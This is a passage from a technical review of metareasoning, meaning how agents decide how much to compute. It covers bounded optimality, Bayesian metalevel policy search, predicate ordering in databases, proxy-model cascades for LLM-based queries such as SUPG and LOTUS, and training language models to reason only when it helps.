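- Metareasoning takes appreciably more computation than planning alone, so the agent has to divide its time between them, which restarts the regress.
- The method in the proof may solve the whole planning problem before it finds out when the agent should have stopped planning.
- The method assumes that the agent knows in advance how the planner's internal state will change.

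Lin therefore uses approximations. One is to make the myopic assumption but repeat the calculation at every step, so the agent can still decide to think again later.

### A fixed charge at the top

If metareasoning uses up part of the budget, how large should that part be? Horvitz and Breese call this the metareasoning-partition problem. They divide the total time into three parts,

t = t_e + t_m + t_mm,

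where t_e is the time spent carrying out a solution, t_m is the time spent planning how to solve the problem faster, and t_mm is the time spent choosing the split between them. They treat t_mm as a constant, because the agent only has to put a few numbers into a formula.

In a simple case of their model, the value of the result is

1 − 1/((k₀ + l·t_m)·t_e) − c(t_e + t_m + t_mm).

Here k₀ is the rate at which the solution improves without planning, l is how much each second of planning adds to that rate, and c is the cost of a second's delay. The best times are

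t_e = 1/(lc)^(1/3) and t_m = t_e − k₀/l,

or no planning at all if that makes t_m negative.

With k₀ = 1, l = 1 and c = 0.01, the agent should plan for 3.6 seconds and then work on the solution for 4.6 seconds. Leaving aside t_mm, this is worth 0.87. Without planning, the agent should work for 10 seconds, which is worth 0.80, so using the formula is worthwhile if it takes less than about seven seconds. If each second of planning added only 0.1 to the rate, the best planning time would be zero.

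The constant charge ends the regress while the agent is running, because the agent uses the formula without first deciding whether to. But the designers had to derive the formula and estimate k₀ and l, and the agent depends on how well they did it. If they estimated l as 1 when it was really 0.1, the agent would still plan for 3.6 seconds. The result would be worth 0.76, which is less than the agent would get by never planning.

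### Choosing a program instead of a computation

In 1995, Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, made this dependence on the designer part of the definition of rationality. They describe four standards:

- A perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility, without needing any time to find it.
- A calculatively rational agent eventually finds the action that was best when it started thinking. In chess, it might take 10^50 times too long.
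- An agent with metalevel rationality finds the best combination of computations and action for each decision.
- A bounded-optimal agent runs the program that does best on its machine, in the environment where it will be used.

Metalevel rationality is their interpretation of Good's type II rationality, and it is where the regress does its damage. It requires the best sequence of computations for every single decision, but finding that sequence takes time as well, and may be harder than the decision itself. Bounded optimality avoids this by comparing whole programs. As Hüllermeier and colleagues write it, the best program is

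P_opt = argmax V(f(P, M), E, U), over all programs P that machine M can run,

where f(P, M) is the behaviour that results from running P on M, and V is the expected value of that behaviour in environment E according to the performance measure U. Any time a program spends on metareasoning delays its actions, so it is already included in V.

Suppose an agent will face many bets like the original one. In half of them exact evaluation costs 1, in the other half it costs 3, and the agent can pay m to find out which. A designer could compare three programs:

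| Program | Average net gain |
|---|---|
| Always compute the exact answer | 4.00 |
| Always use the estimator | 3.70 |
| Check the cost, then choose the better method | 4.35 − m |

If m is below 0.35, the best of these programs checks every time how much computation the exact answer needs. If m is 0.5, the best one always computes the exact answer. It sometimes spends 3 on a case where the estimator would have done better, but a program that avoided those cases would do worse overall. A program that first decided whether to check would be one more row in the table.

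The definition contains no regress, and Russell and Subramanian assume that a machine can run only finitely many programs, so there is always a best one. But it is hard to find, because there are more than 10^300 programs of up to 1,000 bits and the designer also needs to know what problems the agent will meet. The designer then has to decide how long to keep looking for a better program, which is the same difficulty the agent had. It is less serious for the designer, who can do the work once and let the agent use the result for thousands of decisions.

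Russell and Subramanian propose a weaker standard, asymptotic bounded optimality, that is easier for designers to meet. A program meets it if, when given a machine that is faster by some constant factor, it does at least as well on hard enough problems as any other program would on the original machine. They show how to build programs that meet this standard whatever the time pressure, and illustrate their approach with an automated mail-sorting facility.

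### Charging for the choice of program

Game theorists have modelled limited reasoners in two ways. One limits which programs the agent can use. The other lets the agent use any program but lowers its utility as it uses more computation. *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents* (Halpern, Pass and Seeman, 2013) applies both approaches to single decision-makers.

Halpern and Pass take the second approach in *I Don't Want to Think about it Now* (2011). The agent chooses a program, and its utility depends on both the program's output and its "complexity", which can stand for running time, memory, length or how hard the program is to find. In one example, the agent gets $1,000 for correctly saying whether n is prime, loses $1,000 for a wrong answer and gets $1 for passing. If n is a random number near 10^300, a program that says "not prime" without looking at n earns about $997 on average.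 If n is equally likely to be prime or composite, guessing earns nothing on average, and an exact test is better than passing only if it costs less than $999.

The agent may not know how long a program takes or whether its answers are right. Halpern and Pass represent this uncertainty by including mathematically impossible states of the world, such as one in which a prime number is composite. This lets them put a value on information that only makes a calculation easier. Suppose a safe holds a secret worth $1 million, its combination has 40 binary digits, and the agent has time to try about a million combinations. The agent's chance of opening the safe is about one in a million, so trying is worth about $1. If it learns the first 20 digits, it can try every remaining combination and is sure to succeed. Those digits are therefore worth almost $1 million, even though they reveal nothing about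 the secret itself.

Apparent laziness can be rational under the same framework. When Harvard offered its professors new health plans, those who already had a plan were less likely to choose a new one than newly hired professors were. Halpern and Pass explain this with a model in which analysing each plan lowers the agent's utility. Someone who is fairly happy with their present plan may do best not to look at the others.

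Their results depend on when the agent chooses its program. If it already knows n, some program prints the right answer for that n immediately, with almost no penalty for running time, but the agent may not know which program that is. If it has to choose before it sees n, it needs a program that works for many numbers, and there may be no fast one.

Counting a program's computation against the agent's utility doesn't end the regress, because the agent still chooses the program with the highest expected utility, and the computation needed to find that program isn't counted. In their companion work on games, *Algorithmic Rationality* (2014), Halpern and Pass acknowledge that calculating the necessary probabilities takes computation, perhaps a lot of it. They suggest that the theory could also count this computation and the computation used to think up alternatives. But the agent would then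 have to choose how to do those things, and the computation behind that choice would go uncounted unless the theory included it as well.

### Learning how much to think

Callaway and colleagues replace the calculation with practice. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search or BMPS, doesn't try to work out the value of every possible sequence of computations. It uses the fact that, before costs, the benefit of continuing in the best way lies between two numbers that are easier to find, the benefit of a single computation and the benefit of perfect information. BMPS estimates the value of a computation as

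w₁ × (benefit if the agent acts straight afterwards) + w₂ × (benefit of perfect information) + w₃ × (benefit of perfect information about the matters this computation concerns) − w₄ × (cost).

The first three weights add up to 1, and the last is at least 1 because more computations may follow. A computer tries different sets of weights on practice problems and keeps the set that earns the most.

In one test, the agent had two to five options and could simulate them up to 24 times before choosing one. In another, it planned a route of two to six steps through a branching tree, and could discover the reward at any point in the tree in exchange for a score penalty. The table gives average scores after subtracting the penalties for computing, with the planning scores divided by the number of steps.

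| Policy | Choosing an option | Planning a route |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible | 0.660 | – |
| Blinkered | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| BMPS | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| Myopic | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Deep Q-network, a general-purpose learning method | 0.58 | – |
| Compute as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

BMPS achieved 99.1% of the best possible score when choosing an option and 98.4% when planning routes of two or three steps. Nobody knows how close it came on longer routes, because calculating the best policy would have taken well over six hours. The blinkered policy did slightly better than BMPS at choosing an option but worse at planning, for which Callaway and colleagues had to adapt it.

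These scores leave out the time the agent spends on metareasoning, so another test included it. In that test, an emergency manager has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. The penalty is 1 for evacuating a city and 20 for failing to evacuate one that is badly hit, so evacuation is worthwhile if the chance of serious damage is above 5%. The manager initially estimates a 10% chance for each city and can run simulations of one city at a time to improve the estimates.

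A myopic manager would see no value in the first simulation. If it predicts serious damage, she evacuates, as she would have done anyway. If it doesn't, the estimate falls to 5%, where evacuating and staying are equally good. But a second reassuring simulation would lower it to 3.3% and let her avoid an unnecessary evacuation.

Each simulation took between 15 minutes and 24 hours, depending on the version of the test. BMPS took 1 to 3 milliseconds to choose the next city, but Callaway and colleagues allowed 3.6 seconds. Even with this allowance, metareasoning took up the time of at most one simulation. BMPS made better decisions than a policy that divided the simulations evenly among the cities, and its advantage was larger with 30 cities than with 10. However, an even division is a weak baseline, and Callaway and colleagues did not report results for the myopic policy on this test.

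They also left out the time spent learning the weights, because it happens in advance and the manager can reuse the result. For the test with several options, BMPS used 35,000 practice problems, including those used to choose among the best sets of weights. Callaway and colleagues chose this number without a calculation showing that it was the best one. Practice also requires an exact model of how the agent's computations work, which the designers have to supply.

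## How do working systems make the choice, and how well?

BMPS learned how much to compute by training on thousands of similar problems. A database query also involves repetition, because it applies the same predicate to every record, so the choice between evaluating the predicate and estimating its answer can come up a million times. Language models face the choice too, because they can reason at length or reply at once.

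### Which test to run first

A query often combines several predicates, which are tests that a record must all pass. *Predicate Migration* (Hellerstein and Stonebraker, 1993) gives the example of a search for satellite maps from week 17 that show more than 1% snow cover. Checking the week is almost instant, but measuring the snow requires analysing a picture, which can take many thousands of instructions. Database software traditionally treated such tests as taking no time, so it might measure the snow on every map before checking any dates.

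Let s be the share of records that pass a test and e its cost per record. Hellerstein and Stonebraker's rule is to calculate

rank = (s − 1)/e

for each test and run the tests in order, lowest rank first. The rank is always zero or negative, and its size is the share of records the test removes per unit of cost.

Suppose test A takes 1 unit of computation per record and passes half the records, while test B takes 10 units and passes a tenth. Their ranks are −0.5 and −0.09, so A runs first. Every record then takes 1 unit, and half of them take another 10, for an average of 6. Running B first would take an average of 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 10.1. Some commercial databases have sorted tests only by the share of records they pass, which would pick the worse order here.

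Comparing two neighbouring tests, p and q, shows why the rule works. For each record that reaches them, running p first takes time e_p + s_p·e_q, and running q first takes e_q + s_q·e_p. The first sum is smaller exactly when p has the lower rank. Any order that isn't sorted by rank therefore contains a neighbouring pair that the database could swap to save time. The argument comes from W. E. Smith's 1956 work on job scheduling.

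Hay and colleagues showed that no score of this kind can rank computations in general. Such a score works for a database query because the database must keep testing each record until the record fails a test or passes them all.

In Hellerstein and Stonebraker's measurements, sorting by rank cut the snow query's running time from 20 minutes 38 seconds to about 3 seconds, and choosing the order took no measurable extra time. A harder query also had to combine the maps with a second table. Planning that query, which is the metareasoning here, took 0.57 seconds instead of 0.30, and the running time fell from 21 minutes to under 7 seconds.

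The rule assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose A and B each take 1 unit of computation per record and pass half the records, while C takes 2 units and passes a tenth. The ranks are −0.5, −0.5 and −0.45, so the database runs A, B and C in that order and estimates an average of 2 units per record. If A and B pass the same records, B removes none of the records that A passed, and the true average is 2.5 units. Running them in the order A, C, B would have taken 2.05.

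The database also needs to know s and e. Hellerstein and Stonebraker saw little hope of estimating them for a function that the database had never run, so they had users declare the cost. The problem returned when companies began to offer predicates in ordinary language, such as "the customer sounds frustrated", which a language model evaluates one record at a time. In *Cortex AISQL*, Liskowski, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe how software from the data company Snowflake measures each predicate's cost and pass rate while the query is running and reorders the predicates accordingly. Planning that accounted for the language model's cost made queries modelled on those of real customers run two to eight times faster.

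### Cheap scores and a sample of costly checks

Reordering leaves the answers unchanged. To save more, the database has to accept estimates for some records.

In *Approximate Selection with Guarantees using Proxies*, Kang, Gan and colleagues (2020) worked with biologists who wanted to find the frames with hummingbirds in nine months of video of flowering bushes. The video has about 1.4 billion frames, and fewer than one in a thousand shows a hummingbird. A person can recognise a hummingbird reliably but can't watch nine months of video. A small image-recognition model, called a proxy in the paper, can score every frame between 0 and 1, but its scores are unreliable.

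Their method, SUPG, runs the proxy on every record and the costly test on a limited sample. It uses the sample to choose a threshold, then returns every record that scores above the threshold, along with any matches that turned up in the sample. The user sets a target for one of two measures:

- Precision is the share of returned records that really match.
- Recall is the share of all matching records that the system returns.

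The biologists wanted a recall of at least 90%, with the precision as high as possible after that.

Labeling a random sample and choosing the threshold that just reaches the target on it is unreliable. Earlier systems did this, and with a precision target of 90%, they missed the target in up to 75% of runs. Some runs had a precision of only 20%. A sample never matches the whole collection exactly, and a system that tries many thresholds tends to pick one that does better on the sample than on the collection.

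SUPG leaves a margin for both problems. Suppose n labelled records score above some threshold, and a share m of them match. SUPG calculates a lower limit for the true precision,

m − (σ/√n) × √(2 ln(1/δ′)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the labels and δ′ is the chance of error allowed for this threshold. If the user accepts a 5% chance of failure and SUPG tries ten thresholds, each gets a δ′ of 0.5%.

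With 400 labelled records, of which 93% match, the lower limit is 88.8%, so SUPG rejects the threshold for a target of 90%. If 95% match, the limit is 91.5% and SUPG accepts it. Hoeffding's bound, which doesn't use σ, would give a limit of 86.9% in the 95% case, too low to accept the threshold. For a recall target, SUPG uses similar limits to aim for a higher recall on the sample than the user asked for.

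SUPG samples records mostly in proportion to the square root of their proxy scores. Kang and colleagues prove that these weights are the best for estimating the number of matches if the scores are accurate probabilities. They make a frame scoring 0.81 nine times as likely to enter the sample as one scoring 0.01, while weights proportional to the scores themselves would make it 81 times as likely. A thousand frames drawn uniformly at random would include about one hummingbird, which is too few to learn from. Sampling in proportion to the scores would hardly ever include a bird with a low score, and when it did, that one frame would have to represent many others and could distort the estimate. SUPG also spreads a tenth of the sampling probability evenly over all records in case the proxy is inaccurate.

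The guarantee holds even with a bad proxy, because a system can always reach its recall target by returning nearly everything, but the results are less useful.

In one test, SUPG had to find 50 hummingbird pictures among 50,000 images. Paying people to label every image would have cost $4,000. SUPG used 1,000 labels, which cost $80, and the proxy added one cent. The $80 budget was fixed in advance, so it is fairer to compare SUPG with other ways of spending the same amount. SUPG beat random sampling in nearly every test, and Kang and colleagues report that it improved precision or recall by up to 30 times. *Analytical Queries for Unstructured Data* (2025) reports an improvement of up to 20 times in precision at a fixed recall.

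Labels from old data work poorly for choosing a threshold to use on new data. Kang and colleagues chose a threshold using labels for a complete set of clear images, then applied it to foggy versions. The target was 95%, but recall fell to 54% and precision to 77%. When they chose the threshold on one day's video of a street and applied it to another day's, both fell to 89%. SUPG samples the data it is about to search, and it met the target on average in every such test.

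The margins are exact only for very large samples, though Kang and colleagues found that they were reliable with more than about 100 labels. No fixed number of labels can guarantee both high precision and high recall.

### When the costly test is a language model

A system can aim for both if it lets the number of costly tests vary. *Semantic Operators* (Patel, Jha and colleagues, 2024) presents LOTUS, a query system whose costly predicate is a call to a large language model and whose proxy is often a smaller one. LOTUS accepts records whose proxy score is above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower threshold, and sends the rest to the large model. It splits the total allowed chance of failure equally between the two thresholds.

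For a task that included checking 1,000 factual claims, a 70-billion-parameter model took 329 seconds and was right 91.2% of the time. With an 8-billion-parameter proxy, LOTUS took 190 seconds and was right 91.0% of the time.

The savings are far larger when a query compares every item in one list with every item in another. Patel and colleagues matched 250 medical articles with about 24,000 possible drug reactions. Checking every pair would take more than six million calls to the large model and, by their estimate, 25 days. LOTUS found two plans that needed fewer calls, worked out how many each would need, and chose the one that needed 5,290 instead of 27,687. In that plan, the model reads each article once and predicts the reactions. LOTUS then compares the predictions with the list using a fast measure of text similarity, and sends only doubtful pairs back to the model. This took 35 minutes.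 It is not known how much accuracy the plan lost, because nobody ran the full comparison.

Liskowski and colleagues describe how Snowflake gets a similar gain. Its software recognises some of these pairwise comparisons and instead asks the model to pick the right labels for each item from a list. On one dataset this cut the time from 4.4 hours to 3.8 minutes. For ordinary filters, Snowflake's version of a proxy with two thresholds ran two to six times faster than the large model alone and kept 90–95% of its quality.

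Those figures come from the systems' own developers. Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Cascadeability and the Realization Gap*, tested four systems on the same ten collections, totaling 254,369 records. One predicate was whether a court opinion reverses a lower court's ruling. The large model was Qwen 3.6 27B, and three of the systems used the smaller Qwen 3.5 9B as a proxy. Each system had to agree with the large model on at least 95% of records, with at most a 5% chance of missing that target.

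| System | Costly calls skipped | Agreement with the large model | Runs that met the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOTUS | 83% | 97.1% | 982 of 1,000 |
| BARGAIN | 49% | 98.6% | 988 of 1,000 |
| ScaleDoc | 51% | 96.0% | 850 of 1,000 |
| Task Cascade | 79% | 95.5% | 8 of 10 |

LOTUS looks clearly better overall, but most of its failures were on one collection of legal contracts, where it missed the target in 13 of 100 runs. A user who searches only contracts would face that failure rate rather than the average. BARGAIN met the target in every run on the contracts but skipped only 11% of the costly calls, while LOTUS skipped 82%.

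Hou and colleagues also calculated what share of calls each system could have skipped with the best thresholds, chosen in hindsight. For LOTUS and BARGAIN, the shares were within two percentage points of each other on every collection. Since both systems use the same small model, the gap in their actual results must come from how they set their thresholds.

BARGAIN is stricter than it needs to be because it requires 95% accuracy among the records that the proxy decides. The large model decides the rest, and its answers count as correct by definition, so if the proxy decides half the records, 90% accuracy on that half is enough for 95% overall. Hou and colleagues also had to adapt BARGAIN to use two thresholds, and they placed these symmetrically, which may have ruled out better pairs. Some of BARGAIN's reliance on the large model may therefore come from how it was tested.

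### Skipped calls are not the same as savings

The proxy has to read every record. Let r be its price as a fraction of the large model's, c the share of records that the system labels to set its thresholds, and k the share of costly calls it skips. The total, as a fraction of running the large model on everything, is

r + c + (1 − k).

In Hou and colleagues' price list, the small Qwen model costs 28% as much per input token as the large one. With r = 0.28, c = 0.10 and k = 0.83, the total is 0.55 of the cost without a proxy. Skipping 83% of the calls therefore saves only 45% of the money, and a system that skipped fewer than 38% would spend more than one with no proxy. *Beyond Linear LLM Invocation* (2026) makes the same objection to LOTUS, and *Fast LLM-Based Semantic Filtering* (2026) makes it to BARGAIN.

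ScaleDoc avoids most of this expense. For each query, it trains a tiny network as its proxy, using numerical summaries of the documents. ScaleDoc's token costs were lower than those of the large model alone on all ten collections, but preparing the documents took so long that it was faster on only three.

Task Cascade spent more on design than it saved, a failure the theory predicts. It has a language model invent simpler questions whose answers might settle the original one, test them, and assemble the best into a series of cheaper checks. This design work took between 1.6 and 40 hours per query. Although the finished series skipped most calls to the large model, the whole process cost 2.9 to 12.3 times as much as asking that model about every record, and took 9 to 93 times as long. The design work might be worthwhile over millions of new documents, but it never was for a single query on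 one collection.

Agreement of 95% can also be the wrong target. If 4% of records match, a system that rejects every record agrees with the large model 96% of the time but finds no matches. Hou and colleagues built collections with different shares of matching records and scored systems on a measure that combines precision and recall. The systems' scores differed by more than 20 points when 10% of records matched, but by less than 3 when 90% did. Someone looking for rare events should set a recall target, as the biologists did.

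A proxy can replace far more calls to the large model on questions that the large model answers confidently. Hou and colleagues sorted the records in two collections by the large model's confidence in its answers. The best thresholds could have avoided more than 95% of the calls for the most confident cases, whichever system supplied the proxy, but less than 35% for the least confident.

### Training a language model to reason only when it helps

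In these databases, each call to the large model asks for a bare true or false. In other uses, a model often writes out its reasoning first, and every token of reasoning takes computation. De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, made an early attempt to train models to weigh that expense. They based the reward for a piece of reasoning on the value of computation:

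reward = ln P(answer | question, reasoning) − ln P(answer | question) − γ × (number of tokens).

P is the probability the model itself assigns to the correct answer, so the method needs no separate judge. γ sets the penalty per token. If reasoning raises P from 0.2 to 0.8, the benefit is ln 4, or 1.39. If it raises P from 0.9 to 0.99, the benefit is only 0.095, which justifies about a fifteenth as many tokens.

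Because the reward is logarithmic, raising the correct answer's probability from 0.001 to 0.01 adds 2.30 to the reward, more than raising it from 0.2 to 0.8, although the model would still almost certainly answer wrongly. An agent deciding whether to accept a bet would value the second improvement more. De Sabbata and colleagues note that when answers can be checked, the trainer can discard reasoning that leads to a wrong one, which removes most such cases.

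De Sabbata and colleagues had the model write four pieces of reasoning for each question, kept those with an above-average reward, and trained the model to produce more like them. They repeated this process five times. The questions covered school science, common sense, arithmetic and logic. The table compares the results with those from prompting the model to reason step by step and from STaR, an earlier method that rewards only correct answers.

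| Model | Method | Accuracy (rescaled) | Tokens of reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | Prompting | 34.8% | 262 |
| | STaR | 47.4% | 223 |
| | Value of computation | 50.1% | 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Prompting | 56.4% | 254 |
| | STaR | 61.9% | 215 |
| | Value of computation | 63.5% | 146 |

The differences in accuracy between the last two methods are within the margin of error, but the 23% and 32% reductions in tokens are not. These models were small even in 2024, and much stronger ones have since replaced them, but the idea of including a penalty for reasoning in the reward has lasted.

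### Thinking less and thinking where it pays

The same saving in tokens can result from very different behaviour. Suppose half of a model's questions are easy and half are hard. Without reasoning, it answers 95% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly. With 200 tokens of reasoning, these figures rise to 96% and 80%. Assume for simplicity that half as much reasoning brings half the gain.

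| Policy | Average tokens | Easy questions right | Hard questions right | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason fully on everything | 200 | 96% | 80% | 88% |
| Reason half as long on everything | 100 | 95.5% | 55% | 75.3% |
| Reason fully on hard questions only | 100 | 95% | 80% | 87.5% |

The last two policies both use 50% fewer tokens, but one lowers accuracy by almost 13 points and the other by half a point, so comparing them by average token use alone would miss the difference.

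De Sabbata and colleagues tested whether models reason less on easy questions, meaning those the model could answer correctly without reasoning. Every method produced shorter reasoning on easy questions than on hard ones. Their own method produced the largest difference, up to 50% with the 3B model. The standard chat versions of the same models barely adjusted the length of their reasoning.

That is good evidence that the training did more than shorten everything, but weaker evidence that the model could judge individual questions. Reasoning helps mostly with mathematics and logic, and the test mixed those with general knowledge. A model that had only learned to reason about arithmetic and answer everything else directly could show much the same pattern.

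Later methods give the model more information about its budget. TALE estimates how many tokens each problem needs and puts that figure in the prompt, which shortens the reasoning considerably for a slight loss of accuracy. BudgetThinker, from 2025, inserts special tokens into the reasoning to show how much of the budget is left, and trains the model to finish within the limit. Some developers instead let the user choose the budget. The value of computation depends on how serious a mistake would be and how hard the question is, and the user knows the first but usually not the second.

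*Learning When to Plan*, a 2025 paper, gives the clearest sign that a model can learn when to think. It trained language-model agents to play Crafter, a game in which the player gathers resources and survives in a simulated world. Agents that planned only at some moments did better than both agents that never planned and agents that planned before every move. Learning when to skip planning therefore improved play as well as saving computation.

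Besides abandoning correct answers when they reason for too long, models can settle on an approach too soon. Oh and Gobet (2025), in *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)*, cite a finding that models which begin with a poor approach lose nearly 20% in accuracy and seldom recover, even when they later check their work. For such a model, more tokens after a bad start are mostly wasted. As with the robot planners, a few fresh attempts might help more than one long one, if each begins with a different approach.

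### Can a model tell beforehand what a question needs?

Oh and Gobet attribute bad starts to the lack of a step that judges a task's difficulty before work begins. People often have some sense beforehand of how hard a task is and whether they know the answer, and they use it to choose a method or to give up early. Most reasoning systems start writing at once and evaluate the result afterwards. Oh and Gobet propose adding the missing step, based on two theories from psychology. They offer no experiments, so it is unclear whether the benefits would justify the extra computation.

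Hou and colleagues found that small models' own confidence scores ranked records fairly well, with higher-scoring records more likely to match. But the scores were poor as probabilities and usually too high. The scores from ScaleDoc's tiny network were worse. They were too low on fact-checking, while on film scripts and contracts even high scores were often wrong. No single correction would work for every kind of question, so each system has to label a new sample for each query. The models tested were small and had their reasoning switched off, and the strongest current models may have more reliable confidence scores.

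Deciding whether to run a program or infer its output depends on the same kind of self-knowledge. Sultan and colleagues found that GPT-5 could judge very accurately from code alone whether a program halts. However, they didn't test whether the model could choose which programs to run, and high average accuracy isn't enough to make that choice for a particular program.

Suppose an agent loses 20 points for a wrong answer and 3 points for running a program that gives the right one. If the agent believes its guess is 95% likely to be right, it expects a run to save 0.05 × 20 = 1 point, so it guesses. If such guesses are right only 80% of the time, a run would save 4 points on average, and the agent should have run the program. The two options are equally good when guesses are right 85% of the time.

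An agent that meets many such questions can test whether its confidence is justified. It could run the program on the next 100 questions where it feels 95% sure and count how often its guess was wrong. About 5 errors would confirm its confidence, and about 20 would show that it should keep running the program on such questions. If its confidence was justified, the check wastes 2 per question, or 200 in all. If it wasn't, the runs prevent enough mistakes to gain 1 per question, or 100 during the check, and the agent continues to gain 1 on every similar question afterwards.
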